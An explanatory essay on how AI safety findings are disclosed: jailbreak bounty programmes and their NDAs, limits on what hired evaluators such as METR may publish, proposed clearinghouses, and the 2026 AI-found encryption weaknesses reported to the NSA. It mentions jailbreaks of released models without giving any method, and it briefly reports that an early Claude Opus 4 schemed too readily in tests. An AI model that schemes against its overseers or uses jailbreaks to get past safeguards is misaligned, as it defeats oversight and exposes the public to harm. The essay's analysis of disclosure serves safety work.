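Testers report most findings to the developer first. Contracts require hired evaluators to do so, the law rarely directs anyone to report elsewhere, and independent researchers have adopted the practice from software security. This arrangement has advantages, but it protects the public only if the company acts on the report.

### What a developer can do with a private report

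An outside finder usually sees little beyond a model's answers. The developer's staff can rerun the technique on the exact same version, with the safeguards on and off, and search past conversations for signs that someone else has used it. After Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. An official or journalist who received the report first would have struggled to make that comparison so quickly.

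Developers have more options before release. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed too readily in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and included Apollo's advice in the system card, the technical document it published at launch. Only Anthropic had the early version, so nobody else needed to act.

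Telling the developer privately also exposes little. The developer already has the model, so it would learn less that it could misuse than anyone else would. Evaluators can limit leaks on their side too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

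But AI developers, like software vendors, bear only part of the harm when they are slow to fix a danger. Most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would never have been the developer's customers. Fixing the danger can also hurt the developer's business, because tightening classifiers annoys paying customers whose innocent requests get blocked, and delaying a release gives rivals time to catch up.

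### Where a jailbreak report goes

A finder can approach a developer through a bounty, a general disclosure programme, a testing contract or a personal contact. For jailbreaks of released models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers who join must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

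| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only, with an NDA |
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only, with an NDA |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no NDA and no payment |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety matters | No published process |
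| Meta | None in its security programme, which excludes jailbreaks | None |

Google's feedback button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe but has no place to explain the method that produced it. Google argues that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their argument. Even if Google is right, its engineers would still benefit from knowing what to repair.

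Outside ratings do not show this difference well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. The grade covers much more than disclosure, so a company can earn it without a working channel for reporting jailbreaks.

The clearest documented failure is Barton-Cooper's own report to xAI in October 2025, which drew only an automated reply. Someone may have read the report and fixed the problem, but he could not tell whether the danger remained, and so whether he should warn anyone else. Other people were also likely to find his jailbreak. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

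Personal contacts help testers get a hearing, but they do not ensure that the danger gets fixed. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, knows people at several developers. In his experience, companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Researchers without such contacts may never reach the right team.

Developers have sometimes acted quickly, as OpenAI did with FAR.AI's findings on GPT-5 and Anthropic did with Amazon's jailbreak. But OpenAI had given FAR.AI access to test the model, and Anthropic faced a major investor, Amazon, and a government that had cut off access to its product. These cases suggest that private reports work best when the developer already has a reason to listen to the finder. The evidence is thin, though, because developers do not regularly publish how many jailbreak reports they receive or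 how long repairs take, and researchers whose reports led to a quick fix have less reason to write about it.

### Agreements that outlast the fix

A software embargo normally ends after a fix or a deadline, but the NDAs in the two CBRN bounties have no such end, so the developer is under no pressure from a publication date. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

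Such an agreement can also keep a finding from people who need it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the NDAs prevent researchers from telling governments. They are less certain about other developers, because the terms are unclear on whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. A careful researcher would probably ask permission or keep quiet. US law protects people from trade-secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to officials, but a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks may not be a violation.

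The companies also decide how serious each submission is, using criteria they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a jailbreak one developer gives its top severity grade might barely interest another. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade successful jailbreaks as less serious. A shared severity scale is being drafted, but for now a participant who disputes a grade has nobody independent to ask.

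Requiring a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) drives some finders away. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticized it. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Those who decline may stay silent or post their jailbreaks on X. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

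Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that a developer can offer researchers better terms. Anthropic invited them to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Participants can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms are better than those of the CBRN programme because of outside pressure. The US government's intervention had given Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it could handle cyber reports well, and nobody had applied similar pressure over CBRN weapons.

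Safety is another reason to treat the two subjects differently. Software companies can patch the flaws that a jailbroken model finds, but someone who has obtained instructions for a biological weapon keeps them after the developer repairs the model. That risk justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, perhaps permanently. It does not justify withholding the finding from a government's own weapons specialists, or stopping a researcher from saying after the repair that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

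The case for an NDA is stronger before deployment. In 2025 Anthropic ran a bounty in which researchers attacked classifiers it had not yet released. Publishing the results then would have given attackers advance knowledge of the defences. That reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the company has deployed the classifiers and fixed what the researchers found.

### What hired evaluators may publish

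Developers listen more readily to evaluators who test models with their cooperation, but those evaluators depend on them for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models or pairs of models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

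In August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. Sato, a METR staff member, later said the redactions removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

METR negotiated more freedom for an exercise in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the concessions it made for this access. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and left. Companies could also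 redact their own information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such choices.

Developers' control over later work varied. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions,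 and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

Evaluators can still publish criticism when the company has a veto over publication. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, for example, that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models had a small sample and provided little evidence about risk. But published reviews are a biased sample, because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

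Apollo's findings often appear in a section of the developer's system card, as they did for Claude Opus 4. That puts an unfavourable result where customers will look for it, although the developer controls the rest of the document. UK AISI is more independent because it is part of a government, but it too depends on voluntary access. In May 2024 it published test results for five models under colour names, so readers could not tell which developer had the weakest safeguards. That November it and its American counterpart published a joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the model's release. They had tested the model before release, so both governments and Anthropic could learn of any danger before the public did. Most of the detailed terms on which companies may comment on UK AISI's drafts are not public.

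### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic treats a large speed-up as a warning sign because models could improve faster than the company can make them safe. METR interviewed staff and saw training figures, forecasts for a future model and scores from internal models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

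METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow progress. He still thought the redactions were worth accepting if there would have been no report without them.

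METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

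Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's review prompted that announcement, but the sequence of events suggests that an evaluator can influence a developer without publishing its best evidence. But outsiders then have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should show readers enough evidence to form their own views. Other scientists could then check whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly to its client. Cotra, who works at METR, said its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to this standard. The investigation left out the prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. The November assessment is much further from the standard, and METR had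 no power to change that.

A newer arrangement, announced by Anthropic in mid-October, limits the company's power but doesn't remove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. The arrangement would be more credible if an independent person could see the disputed material and rule on it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

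### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it. But a jailbreak fixed at one company may still work at another, so it should stay secret until the other companies have had a fair chance to respond. An NDA that discourages the finder from telling those companies delays their response.

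Commercial secrecy is a reasonable concern when METR's staff work inside the company and read its training data. It is much less relevant when a customer jailbreaks a public product and has learned nothing about how the developer built it. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions combines commercial secrecy with safety, because helping rivals move faster could also increase the danger. That is plausible, but the same reason could be given for removing information whose only value is commercial, and outsiders cannot check which kind Anthropic removed.

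Developers also worry about lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the same fear makes companies reluctant to acknowledge jailbreak reports. Not acknowledging a report is a weak defence, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and the time it was sent, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it. Broad immunity would remove the fear, but also much of the pressure to fix problems. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact that a company accepted and investigated a report as evidence against it,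 while leaving the company liable for doing nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies share less when they fear that regulators will penalize them or competitors will gain an advantage. Its members' 2025 agreement addresses both fears by limiting who receives information and how they may use it. The forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't say how many reports or fixes there were. Only its six members took part in the pilot, so a jailbreak shared there would not automatically reach SpaceXAI or any government.

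Cotra is more sceptical of private exchange. She writes that companies have found it very difficult to share safety evidence with each other, and that their researchers learn mostly from what rivals publish. Both accounts may be accurate. A jailbreak is small and self-contained, and a rival can test it in an afternoon, but explaining how a company trains or monitors its models takes far longer and reveals much more. The forum's channel is therefore more promising for broken safeguards than for dangerous capabilities.

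### Protecting finders and passing reports on

Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). People who find flaws would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make the flaws easier to reproduce and rank. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. New infrastructure would send each report to every company and institution it affects.

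They want a protection called a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by Longpre and a different group of co-authors, describes two parts. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts for asking the harmful questions that testing requires, perhaps relying on universities or other trusted bodies to vouch for them. An account ban can end a project faster than a lawsuit. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a special copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' control over access. Changing copyright law would still leave developers to decide who keeps an account, unless lawmakers also regulated access.

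A safe harbour makes it less risky to send a report, but it doesn't ensure that the recipient reads the report, and one company's promise does not bind a prosecutor or another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose further measures for what happens after a report is sent. They want NDAs to expire after a fix or an agreed period, except for the harmful outputs and full prompts. The NDAs would always allow finders to tell governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their severity criteria and accept submissions all year. A finder could appeal a severity rating to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to sign the decision, and the company would include it in its published statistics. The exception for governments seems the easiest to grant, because a confidential report to a competent official reveals little to attackers.

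FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws directly into the coordination process at CERT/CC. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore get an experienced intermediary without knowing anyone at the developer, and CERT/CC can contact several companies about the same problem. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

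CERT/CC can influence software vendors largely because it is willing to publish their vulnerabilities. It could not responsibly publish a working method for getting weapon instructions from a model, and developers know this. It could still name the company, the severity and the number of days since the report, as Project Zero now does for unpatched software. That would have embarrassed xAI in October 2025 without helping anyone repeat what Barton-Cooper did.

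## What can a government do if it is told first?

A government can gather reports from every developer, compare them with its own secret information and order people to act. A developer can change its own model, but it cannot see what testers have found in its rivals' models, and nobody outside the company has to follow its advice. A government can also keep a finding for its own use. In 2026, AI developers reported weaknesses in internet encryption to US officials before telling the public. That case is the best evidence so far of how a government uses advance notice.

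### Powers a developer lacks

Developers don't share unreleased results with one another, so an agency that hears from several of them may be the only party that knows how widespread a dangerous capability is. Officials can deal with one company if only one model has the capability, but if three models have it, restraining one achieves little, and officials would do better to spend the time warning potential victims.

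A government that receives reports from two developers can also use the overlap to estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound, which neither developer could do without the other's list. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. If one developer finds *a* weaknesses in a system, a second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then such models can find roughly *ab*/*m* weaknesses in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer reports six weaknesses and another reports four. If three appear on both lists, the estimate is eight, and because the developers have already found seven, about one remains. If only one appears on both, the estimate is 24, and about 15 remain. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. AI developers train similar models on similar data,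 so their lists will overlap more than chance would predict and the estimate will be too low.

Officials may also know things that outsiders do not. In the mid-1970s, IBM engineers discovered a powerful attack on ciphers like the one they were designing, which became the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew of the attack and asked them to keep it secret. IBM built the cipher to resist it without saying why, and academics did not publish the attack until around 1990. An agency with such knowledge can tell a developer whether a finding is new, and perhaps whether a foreign service has it. But relying on the NSA had a drawback, because the agency also pressed IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

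Governments can also give orders. After the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, CISA gave civilian federal agencies six days to find and protect their exposed systems. For the most part, CISA can only advise private companies, but regulators have more power over banks and electricity suppliers. A government can also restrain an unwilling developer. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

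### What the recipient may lack

Few agencies have people who can judge these findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. This slightly understates the ability of CAISI, which has tested frontier models alongside its British counterpart. But CAISI is small, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. An American finder who wants expert review is therefore likely to end up at the NSA, which also breaks codes.

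The NSA only partly meets the conditions that Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues set for a government recipient. It has the technical competence and resources, but its security failed badly when the Shadow Brokers obtained its hacking tools. It is also not independent, because it can gain from the weaknesses people report to it.

Governments can also be slow, though more often to warn people than to stop them. Officials cut off Fable 5 within days of its launch. A public warning takes longer because agencies have to check the finding, work out what it means for their own networks and operations, and agree on what to say.

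A government will find it harder to earn trust than to hire staff. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, adopted a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had built in a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Cryptographers remain wary because of it. Developers worry instead that an honest report will lead officials to halt a product or a line of research. Each time that happens, other companies have more reason to withhold their own findings.

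### From finder to defender

The most detailed proposal for handling dangerous capabilities is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its goal is to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public. "Dual-use" here means that defenders could often use the capability too.

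The process starts with a finder, who may work for a developer, an evaluator, a government or a university. The finder sends evidence to a coordinator, a clearinghouse inside the US government that Congress would choose. The law would require some finders to report, and others would do so voluntarily. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to a working group for the relevant danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A named agency leads each group, so that departments don't pass a report around, each expecting another to deal with it.

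The group's members are the defenders, and they can help in different ways. Agencies can assess the likely harm and protect vulnerable systems. The developer can reduce the immediate risk and help design longer-term countermeasures. Cloud companies that rent out computing power can tighten security, keep records of who is running what, and help enforce restrictions. O'Brien and co-authors meant this to be a minimum, so a developer could still call a contact at another company.

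In their first example, testers discover before release that a model is good at cyberattacks. The developer and the government then use it to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that operators can repair them before attackers have anything comparable. In the second, an improved version of an open-source biological design program gives real help with designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the software, so telling its developer first would achieve little. The government instead tracks how the field is advancing and builds up countermeasures over time.

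The weakest part of the plan is deciding what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and co-authors interviewed thought existing definitions of these capabilities were too vague. A company afraid of penalties might report everything, and one that wanted to keep quiet could argue its finding did not qualify. O'Brien and co-authors cited the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, as a warning about over-reporting. Companies send it so many reports that police struggle to pick out the urgent ones.

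The plan also relied on arrangements that did not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results, though O'Brien and co-authors already thought the government was poorly organised to use the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced the requirement. O'Brien and co-authors also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute to do testing, but the institute became CAISI later in 2025.

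### Two other clearinghouses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put their clearinghouse outside government. It would verify the identity of anyone who submits a jailbreak and use outside specialists to check whether the model's answers are dangerous. It would then notify developers and governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each company took to fix its models.

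If everyone is told at once, neither officials nor the company that could fix a jailbreak can hide it from the other. But the body would depend on the companies it grades, because participating developers would fund the bounties. It would also have no power to make anyone act. That matters less for a jailbreak, because the developer can usually act and mainly needs prompting.

The US Treasury has a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle, supported by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Open-source projects also take part. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives reports. Government and industry engineers confirm that each flaw is real, rank it and work on a fix. They also try to keep teams from searching for or repairing the same flaw, which should help with the duplicate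 reports that have overwhelmed open-source maintainers. Officials planned to look for flaws themselves using closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

| | O'Brien and co-authors | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it handles | Dangerous capabilities | Jailbreaks of released models | Software flaws |
| Who runs it | A US government coordinator | An independent body | The Treasury |
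| Who hears first | The coordinator, then chosen defenders | Affected developers and governments together | Clearinghouse staff, then those who can repair the flaw |
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | Operating since July 2026 |

At the launch, Gold Eagle's staff were already accepting and checking flaws, but The Record reported that they were still creating a way to pass them on without leaks. Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who questioned companies' use of NDAs, has warned for years that organisations should not invite reports of flaws before they have the people to sort and fix them. Her warning was about bug bounties and predates Gold Eagle, but it applies here because, until a flaw reaches someone who can fix it, a clearinghouse only adds another place where a thief could steal it.

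Gold Eagle's legal basis is also uncertain. A senior official said that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information made the effort possible, and that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire that September. The law gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share information about threats. It had already lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 during a government shutdown, so companies' lawyers will be aware that the protection may end for reasons unrelated to security.

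None of these arrangements suited what AI developers were finding by then. Gold Eagle's engineers can help patch a program, but not a weakness in the mathematics it relies on. The developers took their results directly to the NSA and CAISI.

### The encryption findings of 2026

On 28 July Anthropic published its two attacks on encryption, neither of which threatened any system in use. That summer, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google were privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

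The administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who say that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had almost stopped in November. The public knew nothing of this until The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. Three days later, The New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

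On the same day as the first of those reports, Anthropic published another theoretical attack, on some of the post-quantum schemes that governments want people to adopt, which are encryption methods meant to withstand a future quantum computer. The attack would itself need a quantum computer, and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes the resources required as being of astronomical proportions. The attack was unrelated to the secret findings, but many readers understandably confused the two.

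On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified or military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (NSA, 2026). It said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and called the danger significant. The NSA, CISA and ONCD, the White House's cyber office, issued a joint statement the same day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA.

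The two official messages are consistent, because a defence ministry has good reason to hurry even if nobody's bank account is at risk this week. NSA notes that adversaries already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A weakness that nobody can exploit until 2029 would therefore still endanger a message sent in 2026 if its contents must stay secret for more than three years. Some devices also have to be replaced rather than updated, because their makers built the vulnerable algorithms into the hardware that checks whether software is genuine.

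Neither notice named the broken algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government or the companies had briefed his firm but he could not give all the details. In remarks collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Those two families protect most web connections, although post-quantum methods increasingly run alongside them.

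On Thursday 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). NIST (2026) issued its own statement the same day, a day after the NSA's.

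Anthropic and OpenAI finally identified themselves as the finders on Saturday 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They withheld their methods. The White House circulated their statement, and a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that people did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin's price had already plunged. The currency relies on elliptic-curve signatures to show who owns which coins, so investors had some reason to worry, but nobody had told them how serious the risk was.

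### An orderly warning or a secret regime?

The events support a favourable view of the response. Two companies found something dangerous and told the government promptly. Officials checked it, warned an ally, and gave the public practical advice without revealing how to carry out the attack. Replacement standards already existed. VandeHei, who calls the whole effort "smart, proactive thinking", reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

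The NSA also acted against one of its own interests, because each organisation that changes its encryption becomes harder for the agency to spy on. EternalBlue shows that the NSA does not always put defence first. The agency gave up less than it might seem, though, because it had announced in 2015 that it planned to move to post-quantum methods, so the warning mainly brought forward a loss it already expected. It can also still try the new attacks on messages it has recorded and on targets that upgrade slowly.

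VandeHei's reporting is also the main evidence for a darker account. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Officials have described government access to new models as voluntary and have published no criteria for rejecting a model. Without criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA held back a model because it endangered the public or because it would have exposed a weakness the agency was using.

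Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, asks whether the NSA already knew about the encryption findings. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new suggests that the NSA did not know, or at least had not told its closest partner. But an agency that had known for years would be unlikely to say so now. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the VEP favours secrecy. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

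A second agency would help, particularly a civilian one whose advice people could follow without suspecting it served espionage. NIST would not entirely solve the problem of trust, because it adopted the compromised random number generator. Briefing independent cryptographers might help more, because they could say publicly that the evidence was sound and the advice sensible without revealing the attack, much as METR did with Anthropic's confidential research data.

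The favourable account fits the known facts about the warning reasonably well, but it fits what the NSA reportedly wants next less well. Geo News reports that the agency has shown AI companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit what commercial users can do with models in this field. The NSA may also require companies to show it any significant code-breaking result first. It is unclear whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them.

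There is a precedent for showing findings to the government first. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, and open research kept growing. The scheme was tolerable largely because researchers could ignore the agency's objections. A mandatory first look combined with security clearances would be much more restrictive, because people with clearances can go to prison for revealing classified information. If the NSA classified an AI company's finding, the company could no longer warn the people who run the vulnerable systems, and the agency would have the same control over the finding that it had over EternalBlue.

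A deadline could prevent most of that. For example, the NSA might get 30 days to check a result and object to particular details, after which the developer could warn whoever has to act. Nothing reported so far suggests that the proposed rules include a deadline.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is comfortable with the government taking the lead. He called encryption a special case and said officials were right to decide that it was up to them "who sees what when". But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

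### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treats how carefully to disclose findings and whether to slow research as separate questions, although the NSA's request had combined them. She welcomes coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks publication of a finding that threatens systems in use may have to wait while experts assess it and prepare a response. But she doesn't think researchers should slow down. People trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. If honest researchers stop trying, the method gets no stronger, and adversaries can keep looking for weaknesses.

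Her company sells products that compute on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in both public confidence and continued research. Her argument still matches the history. As Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, worked out the method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented it again four years later.

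Pausing also avoids creating new attacks that a spy can steal, from a researcher's notes or by copying the model that found them, an advantage that Goldwasser's distinction leaves out. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear this kind of theft by China. The value of pausing therefore depends on how a hostile government would most likely get an attack. Pausing keeps everyone safer if that government would have to steal the attack, but only gives it time to catch up if it can find the attack with its own models.

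The reported figures support the second possibility, though not decisively. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause had used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. But a general estimate may not hold for cryptography, where a country with strong mathematicians could be further ahead than its models suggest, and a country short of computing power could be further behind. A short pause while the companies improved their security would be easier to defend than one with no end date.

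Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries of this kind separately, so if either had kept its findings to itself, the public would still have been exposed to whatever the other's models could find. Secrecy at one company is therefore a poor safeguard once its rivals have similar models.

However, this does not give a rediscovery rate. Anthropic and OpenAI say that each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they do not say whether any were the same. If the lists do not overlap, the fish-counting estimate above would suggest that many more weaknesses remain, which is worse for defenders than finding the same one twice. The companies have also withheld the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the discoveries were. The two searches were not fully independent, because both companies test new models for the same dangers, recruit from the same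 small group of specialists and hear the same rumours. Their results also provide little evidence about whether a weaker model, or an openly available one, could find such weaknesses.

Mathematicians have studied RSA since 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography since the mid-1980s. If the new weaknesses are in those systems, as Prince's advice implies, they went unnoticed through decades of public scrutiny until two companies found them within what the companies call "recent months". The NSA is probably the only organisation that has both companies' dates and methods, so it could estimate how soon a third party will find them. That estimate would be more useful to a bank deciding how fast to upgrade than almost anything in the December notices, and the NSA could share it without revealing the attack.

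### Which governments hear, and when

When a developer tells the US government first, that government also decides which other governments hear. The United States told Britain before the public confirmation of 3 December, but neither country has said how long before. Britain had to vouch for another country's finding without being free to explain it. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he told them those were questions "for NSA".

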